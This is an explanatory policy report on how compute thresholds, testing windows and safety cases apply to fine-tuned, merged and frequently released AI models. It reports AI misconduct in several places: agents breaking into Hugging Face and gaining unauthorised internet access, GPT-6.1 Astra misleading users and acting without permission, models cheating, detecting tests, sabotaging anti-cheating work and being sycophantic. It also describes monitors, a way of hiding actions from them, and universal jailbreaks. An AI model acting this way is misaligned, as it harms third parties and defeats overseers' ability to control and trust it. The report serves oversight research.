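Cursor has claimed that the base model supplied a quarter of the total training compute for Composer 2. When a company tunes another company's base model in that proportion, the tuning uses three times as much compute as the base did. That is nine times the EU threshold, which is a third of the base's compute. In general, the tuning exceeds the threshold whenever the base supplied less than three quarters of the total.

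The EU measures compute in FLOP, but a company might be using GPU-hours, which make RL look larger. This probably wouldn't change the result. In the EngGPT2 project, post-training performed slightly more than a third as many FLOP per GPU-hour as the whole training run. At that rate, 3B in GPU-hours would be about 1.1B in FLOP, still more than three times the threshold.

The tuning company would therefore count as a provider in Europe if it sold the model there and the model was still general-purpose. There is some room for argument about whether a specialised coding model is still general-purpose, but the Commission's examples of narrow models, such as those that only transcribe speech or play chess, are much narrower than a coding assistant built from a general model.

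The tuned model could face stricter duties than its base. If the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it falls below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, while the tuned model's total of 2.4 × 10^25 exceeds it. The company that did the tuning would then be the first in the chain with a duty to assess systemic risk, which is sensible because it did most of the training.

The three state laws would not cover this model, because its total is less than a quarter of their threshold. With a base five times as large, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the tuned model would be a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company that tuned it would be a frontier developer. California's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The tuning alone would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just short of it. Arguably,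 the original run also counts toward the company's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run. If each company is credited only with its own run, neither would be a frontier developer, even though the tuned model would be a frontier model.

The old company triggers would have given different results for the same example. If the base was the last model the developer had fully assessed, a total of 4B would have exactly met Anthropic's fourfold trigger, before any adjustment for better algorithms. It would have fallen short of Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger, though three months of fine-tuning would also have required a test.

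### Example: five tuned models merged by averaging

Averaging is the opposite case, because the final change takes almost no compute. Suppose the base model has a trillion weights and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and five specialists were each trained further with 7% of that compute. To average them, a developer adds five numbers for each weight and divides by five, which takes about 5 × 10^12 operations in total. A third of the base's compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 400 billion times as much.

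The outcome in Europe then depends on who trained the specialists and on whether their training counts as part of the modification.

| Who trained the five specialists | Compute counted as the modification | More than a third of the base? |
|---|---|---|
| The company that merges them, with training counted | 35% of the base | Yes, narrowly |
| The company that merges them, with only the averaging counted | Almost none | No |
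| Five other companies | 7% for each, almost none for the merger | No |
| The provider of the base model | The test doesn't apply | The merged model is still the same model |

The third row is the most troubling, because anyone can do what it describes with models from a public library. In that row, six companies have changed the model without any of them becoming a provider. The Commission could still argue that the merge changed the model significantly, because the one-third test is only an indication of whether a change is significant. But it would first have to learn of the merge, and a company that considers only the compute threshold would have no reason to report it.

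A merge that averages models' weights may well need a new safety review, since experiments by Roy and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues showed that such merging can make a model much less safe without any further training.

The state laws are easier to apply to a merge if the base was already a frontier model. The original training run counts towards the merged model's total, so the merged model is a frontier model too, and a developer covered by the law must publish a report if the merge is a substantial modification under the developer's own framework. The laws are harder to apply if the base was below the threshold. Suppose the base took 6 × 10^25 operations, and the same company tuned five copies with 10^25 each and merged them. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, if all the tuning counts, but only 7 × 10^25 if just one copy's tuning counts. The laws include "any"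 later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model, which favours the higher total, but the legislators were probably thinking of one model trained in sequence.

Neither merge would set off the compute triggers in company policies, because all the tuning together adds far less compute than the old fourfold or sixfold thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a merge that counted as an incremental update would need a full safety review only if it made the model unexpectedly capable.

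### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that rules like these assume larger pretraining runs are the main route to better models, which could soon stop being true. While that assumption holds, regulators can watch the few companies with enough chips and roughly predict how capable the next model will be. But companies began to get large gains from reasoning methods, while reports suggested that their latest pretraining runs had been disappointing. If pretraining reached a ceiling, many more companies could catch up and then look for different ways past it. Regulators would have to watch more companies and would have a poorer idea of which ones mattered.

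Caputo also expected the EU threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption should. The legal definition of a general-purpose model is vague and the authorities have few staff, so they would probably rely on the one clear number. The threshold could miss models whose abilities came from sources it doesn't measure.

Part of this argument is now out of date because large pretraining runs returned in 2026. Lawmakers have also addressed one of the objections. The state laws now explicitly count RL and fine-tuning compute, and the EU requires providers to track compute throughout a model's life. A company that uses its compute for a huge RL run is about as visible under these rules as one that uses it for pretraining.

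The evidence gives more support to the worry about capable models below the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4-Pro falls just under the compute threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although it scored almost the same on the capabilities index as GPT-5, which used nearly seven times as much compute. GPT-5 would fall below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. These estimates are uncertain, but two models of about equal ability could easily fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

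The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. They can make this estimate before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, whereas they can't test ability until they have a model. This advantage is smaller when developers reuse existing models, because they can decide to extend an RL run after a release, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, and a merge may need no reserved chips.

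A better defence of the EU's threshold is that the Commission has other ways to identify a risky model. It can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, but must notify the Commission again if the facts behind a successful case change substantially. The three state laws have no alternative to their thresholds. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

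Caputo also wants to keep regulating compute, and expects that some broader form of regulation will be necessary, because using a lot of compute is still a fairly reliable way to improve a model. One proposal is to count the compute used to run a model as well as to train it, and to have cloud companies report unusually large uses. That would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what a customer was doing, and it still wouldn't detect a merge.

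Compute thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers deserve attention, but a poor way to decide which changes need a new review. A threshold on the base model could bring all later versions of it under the rules, and each released version could then go through a short set of safety tests, however little compute the change took. Caputo suggests that governments offer free or automated evaluations, with a safety accreditation that companies could show to customers and insurers. This would help most with small companies that fine-tune other people's models, since they are the least able to pay for a full review and least likely to cross a compute threshold.

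## Testers' accounts and incidents: safety review when releases are frequent

Laws and company policies specify which changes require a review, but they rarely set how long tests should take or how much access outside testers should get. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints about both. Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send.

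That limit matters most for rare abilities. Measuring the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts takes 25,600 attempts for a set of 100 problems, or almost 26 days at 1,000 attempts a day. A tester with five days could make only 50 attempts at each problem, and would miss many of the things the model can do once in several hundred tries.

### How much time testers have had

Published accounts only loosely support the complaint. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, which left about seven months for testing and safety work. More than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some of those snapshots were unfinished, so the testers may have had the final version only briefly.

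Testing periods were also short before releases reached their 2026 pace. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes called their joint findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preliminary, partly because they had limited time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gave a similar warning about its tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Developers don't publish testing periods consistently, so outsiders can't tell how much they have shrunk.

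Testers can find serious problems quickly. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, reports that FAR.AI, the research organisation he works for, needed only a week or two to find universal jailbreaks for Claude 4.5 Opus and o3. These ways of phrasing requests got past the models' safeguards on almost any subject, and they worked every time. A team with only three days for testing might have found nothing.

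### Why testing is getting harder

A tester's workload depends on how many companies they work with as well as how often each one releases a model. If four companies each release one every seven weeks, a tester who works with all of them gets a new model about every 12 days. A tester who spends three weeks on each would be running nearly two evaluations at once, on average. Reusing existing models adds to this load because a short RL run can be enough to make a new version.

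Tests would be getting more expensive even if releases were rare. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. Each sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI used a cheaper set to test GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, that had only recently become public. But a set like this goes out of date once newer models train on descriptions of the flaws.

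The models are also harder to measure. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't show how much further its abilities go. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. Giving testers another month wouldn't prevent either behaviour.

According to Chan, the windows are short, access is limited and costs are high because companies let testers in voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". If he is right, slower releases would reduce the workload but do little to improve access.

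According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit of ability. This proposal suits reused models particularly badly because the limits would be based mainly on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers get such gains from more RL on an old base model, so the other evaluations would have to detect them.

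### Harm before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests.

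METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies already typically called for evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment. An evaluation measures what a model can do, but someone still has to contain the model during the test.

OpenAI's rules did not require safeguards during development for the agents involved in the break-in. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and required them during development only for models with Critical capability. OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model, and Astra had no part in the break-in, so the agents involved were below that level. OpenAI afterwards tested the safeguards used in its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied its monitoring to all research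 runs in which models used tools.

The table lists the main problems that OpenAI disclosed between July and September.

| Problem | Where it appeared | What OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | A cyber evaluation | Research runs with risky tools, then two weeks of RL |
| Unwanted actions by a long-running model | Internal use | Internal access to the model |
| Possible Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Tests during development | Parts of Astra's development and release |
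| An agent's unauthorised internet access | Training | Training of the most capable models |
| Dishonesty and overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before release | The release |

Only the last case could safely have been left until a pre-release review. OpenAI has made only these cases public, but they show that testing a model before release no longer covers the most dangerous period.

OpenAI moved quickly to slow the release of its Astra model once it had evidence about the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explained that a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments, had left the company unable to rule out Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one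 of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded its capacity to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February.

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned frontier RL run. Meanwhile, it trained smaller models to study their behaviour and check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

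Holding back a run is the only one of these measures that takes effect before the risky model exists. Its weakness is that nobody can test that model yet, and smaller runs may not show how it will behave. OpenAI therefore also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal signals at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour before it is paused, and could do a lot of damage in that time.

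Monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If generating attempts takes three quarters of an RL run's compute, monitoring adds about 15% to the total, which is a modest burden compared with stopping the run for two weeks.

In September, despite monitoring, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October.

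Pausing one stage of development may have little effect on releases if the other stages continue. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents. A company that delays pretraining could keep tuning its existing base models and release several new versions during the delay.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

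OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but abandoned the release on 28 September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new version wrote better, handled complex jobs and was less inclined to avoid work. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on without asking permission, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard.

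OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra before launch is good evidence for keeping a review before release. The model was better at many tasks, so a company that looked only at ability would probably have shipped it. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI's safety standard is extremely high for models it ships to users. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that models in internal use need a high standard too.

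thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further RL runs. Reuse therefore reduced OpenAI's loss from rejecting the model, because the company lost a round of training and a launch date but kept the pretraining. Reuse saves less when RL takes a large share of the compute, as it probably does at OpenAI.

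Keeping the base makes sense if RL caused the faults. OpenAI was still investigating the cause. If the base contributed, the next version could have the same problems. Either way, the next version needs its own tests for honesty and for staying within its permissions.

### Safety cases before an RL run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses safety cases for decisions about developing a model, and counts fine-tuning as development.

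OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should show that they have removed training tasks that reward cheating and that they can contain the model and detect misbehaviour during the run. They should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

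A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes more of the procedure. A second staff member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders from research and safety and to the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate it.

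A trigger based on runs suits reuse better than one based on total compute. It would apply to a developer that continued an old RL run, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, however little compute the extension took. But the paperwork could grow quickly, because a company that trains ten specialists with RL would need ten cases, even if it could copy the parts about the base model and the containment system. And if all ten runs relied on the same containment system, one newly discovered flaw in it could stop them all.

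OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, so they don't apply to merging existing weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two later safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches outside users. These reviews should cover a merged model before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

### Evaluators inside the company

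A company's own staff decide whether to accept its safety cases. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for a particular assessment, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

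Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed any attempt to do so, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

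An earlier pilot suggests that this kind of access is worth having. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A tester with only a rate-limited connection to a finished model would have had little chance of finding that weakness. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

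At its recent pace, OpenAI could release as many as four new versions while Apollo is working. Embedded evaluators are therefore best suited to checking what many versions share, such as training methods and monitoring, while other testers examine each version.

OpenAI chose its own evaluators, so Chan's concern about staying on a company's good side still applies. Anthropic has suggested a stricter arrangement for the industry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that evaluators would have no financial ties to developers, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

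### Retesting after one added skill

If a full review of every version takes too long, a developer can repeat only the tests whose results a change might affect. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, rerunning every jailbreak from earlier rounds of testing to check that its safeguards still blocked them. It also began a new round of attacks. The reruns take little effort, but they cover only old attacks.

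The table shows a hypothetical company adding a code expert to a model that has already been reviewed. The days of work are invented, but the choices follow from the experiments on fine-tuning and merging.

| Tests | Full review (days) | After adding code (days) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of filtered training data | 2 | 1 | Only the new code data needs checking |
| Biological and chemical knowledge | 8 | 1 | A short check for unexpected gains |
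| Persuasion | 6 | 1 | A short check for unexpected gains |
| Cyber abilities | 10 | 10 | Code training could raise these directly |
| Refusals | 4 | 4 | Almost any training can weaken them |
| General behaviour | 4 | 4 | Narrow training can affect unrelated conversations |
| Agents using tools | 6 | 6 | A better programmer may find ways around limits |
| Total | 40 | 27 | |

Partial retesting saves 13 days of testers' work, about a third. But it doesn't bring the release forward if separate teams run the tests at the same time. A full review and a partial one then both take ten days, because the cyber tests are the longest and the company has to repeat them in full.

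The general tests are necessary even though the new skill is narrow. Gleave describes research at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged work meant to prevent cheating. Skipping these tests would save only another four days.

If the short check finds an unexpected gain in biological knowledge, the company has to run the full eight-day test, which brings the total to 35 days. If the persuasion check also finds something, the total is 41 days, one more than a full review. Repairing the model changes its weights again, so the company must repeat at least the 27 days of tests, which brings the total to at least 62 days even if biology is the only problem.

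A side effect that the short checks miss could take far more work to fix than the skipped tests would have taken. Suppose withdrawing, repairing and retesting the model would take 130 days of work. Partial retesting then breaks even at a 10% chance of a fault that only the skipped tests would have caught. If the damage were ten times as great, the break-even chance would be 1%. Partial retesting is reasonable for faults that a company can correct after release, but much less so for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

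### Small changes and rollbacks

Frequent releases can also make review easier. If two versions differ in only one respect, a tester who finds a new fault has a good idea of its cause, and the developer can return to the old version. A large jump between versions changes the base model, the data and the RL at once, so a fault is harder to trace. OpenAI recognised GPT-6.1 Astra's faults partly by comparing it with a recent predecessor.

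Limited use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It also built a test from the Hugging Face break-in. In a simulation without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A company that releases models often gets more chances to learn this way.

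The evidence from the best-known rollback is more mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release, and the withdrawal took about a day. It could do this because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

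OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the sycophancy. The company's tests and a trial with users had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The update was easy to undo, but combining the changes made it hard to trace the cause of the problem.

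Small changes can also add up without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases lowers a model's refusal rate by one percentage point, and random variation in the tests is three points, no single comparison is likely to reveal a problem, but the tenth release's refusal rate will be ten points below the original model's. Testers would be more likely to notice the decline if they compared each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.
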